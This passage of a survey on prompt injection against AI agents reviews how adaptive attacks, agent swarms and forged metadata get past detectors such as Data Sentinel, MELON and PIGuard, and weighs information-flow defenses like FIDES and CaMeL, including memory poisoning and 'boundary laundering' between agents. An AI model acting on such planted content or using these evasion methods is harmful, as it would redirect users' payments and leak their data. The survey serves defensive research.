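Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key, followed by the untrusted text, and asks it to repeat the key and ignore the rest. If the model fails, something in the text has probably interfered, so the defense flags an injection. Its designers also trained the detector against adaptive attacks and reported a miss rate near zero. Nasr and colleagues tried to make an agent assigned to classify a text's sentiment detect spam instead, and vice versa. Their attack redefined the terms of the task rather than telling the model to drop it, so the detector model still repeated the key while the agent performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

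MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarize what the tools returned. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the data, not the user, so MELON blocks it. This works if planted text has the same effect in both runs. The search attack found texts that triggered the harmful call only in the real run, and reached a 76% success rate without any information about MELON. An attacker who had read the MELON paper could look for such texts deliberately, which raised the success rate to 95%.

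Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows a system's design and lacks only a key, which the operator can change if it leaks. Data Sentinel has such a key, but the attack worked without it. MELON has mostly its design to keep secret, and its designers published it. An attacker who didn't know the design still succeeded in three out of four cases, so hiding it would have left most of the problem in place.

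### People against automated search

At least one competitor defeated every challenge in the human competition. People succeeded in all 29 scenarios that they and the search attack both tried, and the search attack succeeded in 69% of them within its 800 queries.

The comparison somewhat overstates how well people did relative to the search. A scenario counted as a human success if any participant broke it, and up to several hundred people might have tried, while the search had one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions also failed. Against MELON, for example, no more than 2.4% succeeded on any of the six models, by a strict count that also required the agent to finish the user's task. The 100% therefore shows that a working attack existed in every scenario, not that an average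 attacker would find it quickly. The existence of an attack matters more, because anyone can copy the text once it has been written.

### Cheaper attacks and vaguer requests

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of help, which leaves open how an ordinary outsider would do. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that gets much less. It isn't told which defense is running or what the user has asked for. Its only feedback is how many times each planted text succeeded, which an outsider could get by counting the payments that arrive, for example. A language model analyzes the earlier attempts, suggests possible reasons they failed and writes a new one, six times in all. Each text also has to work for many different user requests.

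The tests covered ten defenses in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked the stock attack completely but let through 28.0% of the new attacks. The rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter, a language model that rewrites tool results to remove injections, and from 7.2% to 15.4% for Protect AI. The increase was smaller with a more resistant agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where PIGuard's rate rose from zero to 4.6%.

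The attack success rates of 28.0% and 4.6% against PIGuard are well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues measured. The agents, tasks and attackers all differed. Nasr and colleagues' search could tune a text to one scenario and had access to PIGuard's confidence score throughout. But when Ma and colleagues told their attacker why each attempt had failed and what score PIGuard gave it, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote texts that the agent then ignored.

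One of their cases is almost the same as the bill example. PIGuard recognizes the stock message as an instruction and removes most of it. The adaptive version contains no instruction for a filter to detect. It looks like the rest of a bill, with the attacker's account as the payee, so PIGuard passes it unchanged and the agent pays. A person reading the file would also have trouble spotting the attack without knowing the supplier's real account number.

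In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in agents that read the web and write reports. In 3,520 sandboxed runs, ordinary injections almost never worked. But planted pages containing only a made-up standard for comparing products, with no instructions, made the attacker's choice the top recommendation in 16 to 28% of reports. Injection detection failed against these pages.

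An attack's success also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues sort requests into three groups. A *fully specified* request names the action and all its details. A *param-open* request names the action but relies on a document for details such as the payee of a bill. An *action-open* request relies on the document for the action itself, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list. With GPT-4o-mini and no defense, the stock attack succeeded in 43.3% of fully specified cases, 63.9% of param-open cases and 87.5% of action-open cases. With PIGuard running, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified cases and 54.2% of action-open cases.

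The explanation is plausible because an extra item on a list looks like part of the job when the user has asked the agent to follow that list. The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, since only four of the 57 user tasks were action-open. A second benchmark with twelve such tasks showed the same order in two of its three environments and no clear order in the third.

Three out-of-band defenses, ROPE, DRIFT and Progent, did better, keeping the success rate of both attacks at or below 11% in each group of requests, including the vague ones. ROPE blocks a call when a sensitive argument comes from untrusted content and not from the user. DRIFT holds the agent to a plan made from the user's request, and Progent checks each call against privilege rules. The adaptive attack gained most against DRIFT, which also uses a language model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's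 task. Against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 6.4% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the stock attack. In a small test, Narisetty and colleagues found that adapting the attack did not raise its success rate against Progent.

Ma and colleagues rate CaMeL the most effective defense overall. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a second model, which cannot call tools, reads the untrusted data. CaMeL also caused the largest loss of ordinary utility on four of the five agents. Another defense, DRIFT, lowered utility from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Rewording an attack does little against defenses of this kind, but they protect the user only if their policies are right.

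### Frontier models and stronger attackers

By late 2026 the leading models resisted most of the attacks that had worked a year earlier. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks collected in a large public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind team asked whether prompt injection was solved or whether the attackers had become too weak to show that it wasn't.

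The attacker is a group of 16 agents in eight teams. Each team starts with a different strategy, and the agents post notes to one another and can see the best attempts so far. Each agent may test 20 texts per scenario, so the group can query the defended model 320 times. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker has a harmless goal, such as getting the model to log a health reading while the user is booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to separate the ability to ignore instructions in data from the ability to recognize harmful actions. An attack succeeds only if the model calls the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments.

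Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the strongest attacker and the strongest defender. When it attacked another copy of itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within the full budget. It succeeded in 90% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 99% against each of the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash.

The result for Gemini 4 Argon depended heavily on the attacker. Three older Gemini models, using the same method and 150 queries, never succeeded. An evaluation with any of them would have accurately reported a 0% success rate for adaptive attacks. "Adaptive" describes the attacker's procedure, not its skill, so a claim based on an adaptive test still assumes that future attackers will be no more skilled than the one tested.

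These figures don't estimate how often an attacker could steal from a Gemini user, because Google had switched off the safeguards outside the model, and a model that will log an unwanted health reading may still refuse to send money to a stranger. A small trial on AgentDojo used harmful goals and had Google's safeguards outside the model switched on. Against Gemini 3.6 Flash, a swarm running on GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, using up to 25 queries in each. A publicly available adaptive attack succeeded in 2.

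Fixed and adaptive jailbreaks also gave different results. In *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), disguising a harmful request in a fixed way almost never worked on two Anthropic models, but the strongest adaptive search succeeded against one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, on 11.5% of requests.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can plant many texts needs only one to work, so a low success rate per attempt can be misleading. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

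P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for a 2025 Anthropic model in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Single attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time. With p = 0.047, the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The reported rates were 33.6% and 63.0%.

The formula overshoots because it treats all cases as equally hard. If the chance of success p differs from case to case, the correct expression averages over the cases:

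P(k) = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ]

For the same average p and more than one attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is always lower when p varies between cases. The first few attempts succeed on the easy cases, which leaves the hard ones for later attempts. The figures closely fit an extreme split in which 37% of cases are immune and each attempt on the other 63% works 7.5% of the time. The formula then gives 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Other mixtures could fit as well, so this doesn't show that a third of the cases are immune.

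The attacks are also not independent. According to the model's system card, the safety report Anthropic published with it, Gray Swan selected them from texts that people had written in a competition and that worked on several models. Many probably share an approach, and a model that resists one will tend to resist similar ones. The 4.7% to 63.0% series comes from this fixed pool, although Narisetty and colleagues attribute it to an adaptive attacker in coding tasks.

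An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, which should make later attempts better than the first. Anthropic tested this separately with Shade, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan. In coding tasks, with no extra safeguards and the model reasoning at length before acting, the attack success rate rose from 0.3% after one attempt to 10.0% after 200. If every attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the rate after 200 would have been about 45%. Differences between cases evidently affected the result more than what the attacker learned.

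When the same model operated a computer through its screen and reasoned at length, Shade never succeeded, even with 200 attempts. Without the long reasoning, Shade succeeded within 200 attempts 28.6% of the time, or 14.3% with extra safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model with long reasoning had saturated the test and said it would develop stronger attacks. The 200-attempt rates are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 scenarios. If so, an attack with a true success rate of 19% would still fail in all 14 about 5% of the time.

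The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had much worse results. VentureBeat reports that attacks on it in a graphical interface, again with long reasoning, succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards. The attacker may have improved, the model may have become less robust, or both. In coding tasks, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, so a single figure for a model can hide large differences between its uses.

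Figures from mid-2026 are lower again. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Developers change their tests and attackers between models, so these numbers do not form a single trend, but they are hard to explain without real progress. It is less clear how long the rates will stay this low against stronger attackers, since the swarm succeeded against models that had looked secure.

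### What defenders reply

Some defenders object that adaptive studies give attackers more information and more attempts than real attackers would have. An outsider usually can't see a detector's confidence score, and hundreds of failed attempts on a live product might get noticed. The objection has some force for the strongest models, since more than half of the swarm's successes against Gemini 4 Argon came after the first 150 queries. It is weaker for the twelve defenses of 2025, most of which were broken within a few dozen queries. Ma and colleagues' attacker succeeded with six rewrites and no inside information, although it tested each text on several user requests. An attacker can also test attacks on their own account, where the victim sees nothing, and then use the finished text once.

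Another reply is that most attackers are not this determined. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to install and that they block some unsophisticated attacks. A company that faces mostly copied injections may gain a lot from a filter that a skilled attacker could beat, provided the filter doesn't badly disrupt ordinary work. But the argument for buying the filter then depends on the current mix of attackers, and it no longer holds once someone publishes an injection that beats the filter.

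Defenders also say that no single layer has to be perfect. Anthropic reports a browser test that gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. An extra layer adds less protection when it fails on the same attacks as the others. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% when their failures are independent, but up to 10% when the same texts get past both. An adaptive attacker looks for such texts, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors as well as single ones. Kurakin and colleagues still recommend defense in depth, because hardening the model alone was not enough. A layer that constrains actions, such as a fixed payment rule, complements a detector better than a second detector does, because wording that gets past the detector has no effect on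 the rule.

Developers have started to train models against an attacker that keeps improving, as adversarial training did for image classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, trained through self-play, that OpenAI uses to find weaknesses before it releases a model widely. OpenAI says it built the attacker partly because its latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests. Training against such an attacker supports a security claim better than a fixed list of attacks does, but the claim covers only attacks that the attacker can find. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Anthropic warned in the Opus 4.5 system card that determined attackers with time to iterate would probably do better than its figures showed.

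## Whether data is labelled correctly

Information-flow control enforces rules such as "pay only accounts that come from a trusted source". The digits of an account number don't show where it came from, so the software relies on a label that someone attached when the number entered the system. Information-flow control is therefore only as reliable as these initial labels.

### How labels combine

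*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's version of information-flow control for agents, which gives every piece of data two labels. Several later papers build on this version or compare their own systems with it.

The integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data. In the simplest scheme, it is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both. T ⊔ T is T, but T ⊔ U is U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

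The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data, and here the join is the intersection of the sets. Suppose the user and the supplier may read a bill, and the user and an accountant may read a bank statement. A summary of both is then for the user alone:

{user, supplier} ⊔ {user, accountant} = {user}

An ordered set of labels with such a join is called a lattice. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's input shaped its output, so as a precaution the output takes the join of the labels on everything in the context. A tool's result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool reads.

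Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reduce the policy to two rules:

- *Trusted action.* A call with real consequences goes ahead only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. The rule can also require particular arguments to be trusted.
- *Permitted flow.* A call that sends data out goes ahead only if every recipient is in the data's reader set.

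A tool that sends data out may run if either the agent has not read untrusted text or every recipient could already read the data. The user can therefore ask the agent to send a private document to someone new, but only if the agent has not read untrusted text.

### The bill with its labels

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file. The supplier sent the file, and an outsider may have altered it. The table gives each item's integrity label and reader set, first for a simple agent that puts tool results straight into its context, then for FIDES.

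| Item | Simple agent | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
| Contents of the file | (U, {user, supplier}), in the context | (U, {user, supplier}), hidden in a variable |
| Context after the file is read | (U, {user, supplier}) | (T, everyone) |
| Decision to pay | (U, {user, supplier}) | (T, everyone) |
| Account number | (U, {user, supplier}) | (U, {user, supplier}) |
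| Payment | Refused | Depends on whether the rule covers the account number |

The simple agent can't pay any bill from an untrusted file, genuine or forged, because reading the file makes its next decision untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the file's contents in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. The planner calls a quarantined model, a second language model with no tools, to extract the account number and the amount. The output goes into another variable, which the planner passes to the payment tool without seeing its value. A planted instruction may corrupt the quarantined model's output, but it can't make that model call a tool, and the output keeps the untrusted label.

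The account number is still correctly labelled as untrusted when it reaches the payment tool, but the label alone doesn't solve the problem. If the rule covers only the decision to pay, it blocks the planted instruction, but money can still go to a forged account number. If the rule also covers the account number, it blocks payment of genuine bills too.

FIDES can also open a variable and read it, but this makes the context untrusted. When the planner needs only a small fact, it can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list. A policy may allow such an answer to influence a consequential decision because one bit leaves little room for an instruction.

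### What FIDES proves and assumes

The property that Costa and colleagues prove is *explicit secrecy*. Let d₁ and d₂ be two states of the data that the tools work on, and write d₁ =_L d₂ if they agree on everything public. Let g be the combined effect of the steps the agent actually took. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

If someone changed only the secrets and the agent repeated the same steps, the public data would come out the same, which means no secret has been copied into a public place. The corresponding protection for integrity is the check that refuses consequential calls labeled untrusted.

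Costa and colleagues treat user messages, system messages, tool descriptions and the models themselves as trusted and public. In their threat model, the attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some calls. The threat model excludes timing and the size of network packets. They also assume that labels come attached to the data or that software can infer them from the data or its context.

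On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent with no label checks, according to a count that Costa and colleagues corrected by hand. None succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. When FIDES hid text in variables but did not check labels, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding the text was not enough. The policies in this test did not check tool arguments, so the result does not show whether FIDES would stop an attack that used a forged account number.

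AgentDojo supplies no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targets it. This rule gives a clear baseline, as they intended, but it takes the labels from the attacker's own list of targets. The test therefore measures how well FIDES enforces labels that are correct for these attacks, but not how often a developer without that list would label the data correctly.

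One banking task shows how the rule can mislabel data. The user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The subject line of a transaction counts as untrusted, but the amount counts as trusted because no attack in the benchmark uses it. FIDES hid the subject lines, flagged one transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password, which the policy allowed. But a stranger who sends the user money also chooses the amount, so they could influence that decision.

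### CaMeL's plan, interpreter and tags

Google DeepMind's CaMeL uses the same pair of models, but its planner writes the whole program in advance. The program is in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it and makes the calls (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). For the bill, the program would read the file, get the payee and amount from the quarantined model, and call the payment tool.

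CaMeL's interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. One tag lists the value's sources and another lists its permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function takes the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. These tags serve the same purpose as FIDES's labels but record in more detail where a value came from.

CaMeL needs the tags because a fixed plan can still use bad data. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a program that reads a message channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address there, and emails that address. Anyone who can post in the channel can change which address it uses without changing the program. Their extension, CaMeLoT, traces such dependencies before the program runs and can reject the program at that point. One of its sample rules forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount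 derives from untrusted data, which would stop the bill payment.

The two designs differ in what the planner can learn during a task. A FIDES planner works step by step and may read a variable's contents if the task requires it. A CaMeL program can branch on a value but can't add steps that its planner did not write. CaMeL's planner also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so researchers who test CaMeL add those formats to the tool descriptions.

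### Who sets the first label

Every rule described so far relies on existing labels. Narisetty and colleagues call the assignment of labels the under-specified part of the trusted base. In FIDES, developers write tool wrappers that label the results. In CaMeLoT, the rules for assigning provenance are part of the security configuration. Systems also differ in what they do when a label is missing.

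| System | Who supplies the first label | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Developers, through tool wrappers | The deployed version treats the data as trusted, according to Narisetty and colleagues |
| CaMeLoT | Whoever configures the provenance rules | External tool output counts as untrusted |
| SPA | Whoever deploys the agent, tool by tool | A plan that retrieves a stored result with no label fails |
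| APPA | Whoever writes the tool's contract | The data is "Unknown", and sensitive calls that depend on it fail unless an approved conversion gives it a label |

The default for unlabeled data determines who notices a missing label. If the system treats unlabeled data as untrusted, a missing label blocks a legitimate task and a user complains. Treating it as trusted causes no visible problem until an attacker finds the mistake.

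Labels also have to be available before a tool call, because checking afterwards can be too late. *APPA* gives the example of a single tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside recipient. The context contains nothing secret when the agent makes the call, so a monitor that checks only the context would allow it. APPA combines the context's label with the one the tool's contract declares for its output, and checks the result before the call runs. It checks again when the tool returns its output, but if the contract was wrong, the email has already been sent.

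A user can also undermine the labels by accident. If the user pastes the text of the bill into the chat instead of pointing to the file, the software treats it as trusted, as it does everything the user enters. The planner then reads the outsider's line as part of the request, and the quarantined model never processes it. FIDES allows other labels on user messages, and an interface could mark pasted passages as untrusted if it can distinguish them from what the user wrote.

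Many tool results mix data from several people. A bank's transaction list, for example, contains dates that the bank generates and subject lines that strangers write. FIDES can label each field separately, although its AgentDojo version gives a nested record a single label. Finer labels block fewer tasks but require someone to know who controls each field. Free text may have no fields to label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests practical boundaries, such as the message or website a passage came from. A website is a coarse boundary, though, if its pages include comments from strangers.

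### How often tools carry labels

Evidence about labeling in real deployments is scarce. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) provides the most direct figures, from a random sample of servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Servers can annotate each tool with hints, such as whether it only reads data or can destroy it. Of 2,766 tools on 195 servers, 58.8% had no annotations. Among the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none.

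Developers tend to annotate all of a server's tools or none, which suggests that annotation depends more on their habits or software than on each tool's risks. Coverage looks 17.3 percentage points higher in curated samples because they contain many reference servers, whose developers annotate their tools. A company that judged the ecosystem by well-known servers would overestimate coverage on the rest.

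These annotations are only loosely related to the labels that information-flow control needs. They mostly describe what a tool does, while an integrity label depends on who could have written the data the tool returns. The study also records only whether annotations exist, not whether they are correct.

These papers give no comparable figure for labels inside an organization. The FIDES, SPA and APPA evaluations use labels or contracts that the researchers supplied, and none compares a company's labels with who can actually edit its files. Even a small error rate could matter, because an attacker needs only one source wrongly marked as trusted. If 2% of sources had that error and an agent drew on 50 independent sources, the chance that at least one had it would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

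### Labels in memory and between agents

A correct label can also get lost after the data enters the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which text in an untrusted document or website caused the app to save instructions to its long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. Memory was meant to hold the user's own preferences, so the app treated anything stored there as trusted, even if it came from an untrusted source.

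*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a two-day version of the bill example. On Monday the agent fetches an invoice and saves its details. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA stores the invoice, its label and a short description separately. The planner sees the description, which an earlier planner call wrote without seeing the invoice. The payment step retrieves the invoice itself, with Monday's label still attached.

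To test this, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's tasks into several requests each. With flow control off, the agent found the stored result it needed in 95.4% of the cases where an earlier step had saved one, so hiding the contents from the planner rarely prevented reuse. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time without flow control and 0.2% with it. Even when the planner could read the stored contents and flow control was off, they succeeded only 0.6% of the time, so they evidently posed little threat to memory. Girrens and Wang call them a weak test of delayed injection.

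Keeping a label on data is useful only if a rule checks it. *APPA*'s tests include a FIDES configuration that does not check data moving from memory to the user. Against this configuration, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded when prompts encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions. APPA's designers wrote the configuration, so the result shows the effect of an incomplete policy rather than the best FIDES can do.

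Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had it summarized, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents kept the instruction away from their planners. But the coordinator placed the summary inside its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. That agent's planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

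Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it is possible in any system with at least two agents and at least one tool with untrusted output, assuming that a user can ask any agent to pass one tool's output to another tool. In such a system, some request lets untrusted data reach an agent's planner as an instruction, even if each agent is protected separately.

In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate over five models was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. About nine attacks succeeded in the 4,745 runs behind the 0.2% figure, all through boundary laundering. The low rate is weak evidence that handovers are safe, because AgentDojo's attacks were not written to exploit them and the purpose-built attack worked.

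The repair gives each handover two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and values in the data channel keep their tags. No attacks succeeded after this change. On a separate set of industrial tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points, and the repair lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average.

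### Implicit flows

Data can influence an action without being copied into it. Suppose the user says, "If the bill is marked urgent, pay my landlord today. Otherwise pay on Friday." The landlord's account number and both dates come from the user, so every argument is labelled as trusted. But whoever wrote the bill decides when the payment is made. This kind of influence is called an implicit flow. It can also leak a secret if the secret determines which of two harmless calls an agent makes and an outsider can see which one it made.

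Explicit secrecy excludes these flows by design, because it compares only runs in which the agent takes the same steps. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference, a stronger property that covers them, but rejected it as too restrictive because the agent could use almost no tools with public effects after reading anything secret. CaMeL has a similar limit. Untrusted data can influence which of the planner's branches a program takes, though it can't add a new one.

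How much this matters depends on the branches. Choosing between two payment dates may be harmless, but choosing between "approve the refund" and "reject it" may be all an attacker wants. FIDES has a related problem with short answers. It labels a yes-or-no answer as carrying at most one bit, but joining two such labels gives the same label again, so ten answers can carry ten bits under a label that records at most one.

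SPA does track implicit flows. It keeps one more label, the program-counter label *pc*, for the decisions that led to the current step. At a branch with condition *p*, it updates the label to

pc′ = pc ⊔ label(p)

and joins the result to every step inside the branch. Because the condition depends on the untrusted bill, both payments to the landlord now count as untrusted, and SPA rejects the plan before any tool runs. Loops work the same way. A request to pay everyone on an untrusted list fails even if each payment's details come from a trusted address book.

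### Label creep

Joins can only make labels more restrictive, so over a long task more and more of the agent's data becomes untrusted or readable by almost no one. This problem is known as label creep or label explosion. If each item an agent reads has an independent 10% chance of being untrusted, the chance that its context is still trusted after 20 items is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

When Costa and colleagues added label checks to a simple agent, the share of benchmark tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack and from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking. FIDES's variables recovered part of the loss, raising completion to 47.6% on Slack and 52.5% on banking. Many of the remaining banking failures were tasks like the bill example, where the agent has to read a file and act on it.

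SPA's results show that the last step, flow control, can add little security on a static benchmark. With a fixed plan but no flow control, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks. All four were against one banking task, apparently the same one that Costa and colleagues describe as scheduling a payment after reading a file. Flow control stopped them, but completed tasks fell to 29.0%, mainly because legitimate plans also pass outside data to important tools. An operator seeing these figures would be tempted to switch flow control off, but the four attacks it stopped are close to what an outsider with a forged bill would try.

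Operators can also weaken a defense by relaxing how data is labelled, without removing any checks. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after an injection detector clears it, but warn that such steps can weaken the guarantee. Adaptive attacks that beat the detector could then get malicious documents labelled as trusted.

### Making exceptions without discarding the labels

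Endorsement is a more careful exception, in which someone with authority declares a particular piece of untrusted data trusted for a given purpose. Prudentia, by Kolluri and colleagues, adds endorsement to FIDES. If a user wants the agent to carry out ten items from an emailed to-do list, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. Prudentia also gives the planner information about labels and policies, so that it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES.

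That count assumes that a person would approve every action that fails a policy check, and the runs contained no attacks, so it measures the workload but not whether people endorse the right things. A mistaken endorsement can also do more harm than a mistaken approval. Approving a payment shows the user one account number, while endorsing the bill lets the planner read the whole file as trusted text, including any instruction the outsider planted.

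An agent can also read untrusted data in a separate context and discard that context afterwards. In APPA, the agent can start a child branch that reads the data without changing the parent's labels. The child returns only values in a form that the parent fixed beforehand, such as a ticket number and a severity level. With one model, APPA completed 88% of tasks on its designers' own set of business workflows, compared with 56.5% without child branches. A manipulated child can still return a false value in the right form, so an account number returned this way is no more reliable than before unless the operator has chosen to trust it.

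APPA also handles the many tools that have no annotations, by letting Unknown data move freely until a sensitive call depends on it. At that point an approved conversion, called a cast, may assign a label up to a ceiling set in advance. A company can therefore start by labelling a few important tools and add labels where calls fail. *APPA* proves that a check that passes this way would also pass with complete labels, as long as each cast assigns a label at least as restrictive as the correct one. The original assumption therefore still applies, but only to the casts, which are fewer than the tools and easier to audit.

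Plan-first designs such as CaMeL and SPA depend less on labels, because a mislabeled file can't change the plan unless it arrives in the user's request. But the file can still supply a forged account number that passes the payment check.

Signatures could make the first label more reliable. If the supplier signed the bill, the assistant could detect that an outsider had changed it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation, or code changes from an authenticated maintainer, might justify looser restrictions. It also cautions that a signature shows where data came from, not that the data is safe or correct. A thief who has taken over the supplier's account can sign a bill too, so the operator still has to decide which signers to trust and for which payments.

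## Whether metadata can be forged

Agents often use metadata, such as an email's sender, to decide what to trust. Suppose the user says, "Pay the bill our supplier emailed." The mail service adds the sender's address and the sender writes the body, but both reach the model in one block of text, and the model has to infer where one ends and the other begins. An outsider who can't send mail from the supplier's address may still be able to write a body that the model mistakes for an email from the supplier.

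### What agents treat as fact

| Metadata | Who supplies it | What the agent uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Sender of an email | The mail service | Deciding whether a bill comes from the supplier |
| Author and role on a comment | The hosting site, such as GitHub | Telling a project maintainer's advice from a stranger's |
| Element identifier | The agent's page-reading tool | Choosing which button on a web page to click |
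| Record of past tool calls | The agent's own software | Knowing which checks have run and what they found |
| Tool description | The tool's developer | Choosing a tool and filling in its arguments |

Outsiders can forge metadata that appears to come from the mail service, the hosting site or the agent's software, even though they control none of these. The attack only requires that the model mistakes the forgery for real metadata. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) showed this under a threat model in which the agent, its tools and the websites it visits are all benign. The attacker can post content that the agent will later read, such as an email or a product review, but can't change the system prompt or the user's request.

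The attacker also has to know how the agent formats the data it gives its model. Choi and colleagues recovered these formats by reading open-source code or inspecting software on their own machines. When a format existed only on a vendor's servers, they got the model to reveal it, which they concede will not always work.

They call the attack agent data injection and define it by comparison with ordinary instruction injection. Let M(I, T, U) be what the model produces from instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U. The attacker's text A always arrives as part of U. In an instruction injection, the model responds almost as if A were part of the instructions:

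M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

In a data injection, it responds almost as if A were part of the trusted data:

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

A defense that separates instructions from data prevents the first outcome but not the second, because T and U are both data. The agent keeps working on the user's task but gets a fact wrong.

### How a parser and a model read the same record

Tools usually return records in a format such as JSON, which uses braces, colons and quotation marks as delimiters between fields. Before a tool inserts text from a stranger, it escapes any delimiters in that text, marking them as ordinary characters. The parser, the code that reads the format, follows a fixed grammar that treats escaped delimiters as text, so it finds one email with one sender, whatever the body contains. Correct escaping stops SQL injection for the same reason.

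A language model, by contrast, has learned from examples what records look like, and it estimates where each one ends. If part of an email's body resembles a second email, the model may treat it as a separate email, even when the delimiters are escaped or wrong. In the bill example, the mail tool correctly returns one email from the outsider, but the model reads two, the second apparently from the supplier.

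Choi and colleagues measured this with 157 test cases. Of these, 112 used JSON records such as emails, calendars and GitHub comments, and 45 used web pages. Each case asked a model to find a fact, such as who wrote the first comment, or to process a whole record, for instance by counting events. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data.

| Model | Attack success, JSON | Attack success, web pages |
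|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the models answered 81 to 85% of the JSON questions and at least 97.8% of the web questions correctly, so they could usually read the formats. The attack rates seem to be based on fewer cases than the total of 157. The web rates are all multiples of one fifteenth and the JSON rates all fit 67 cases, so the web column ranks the models only roughly.

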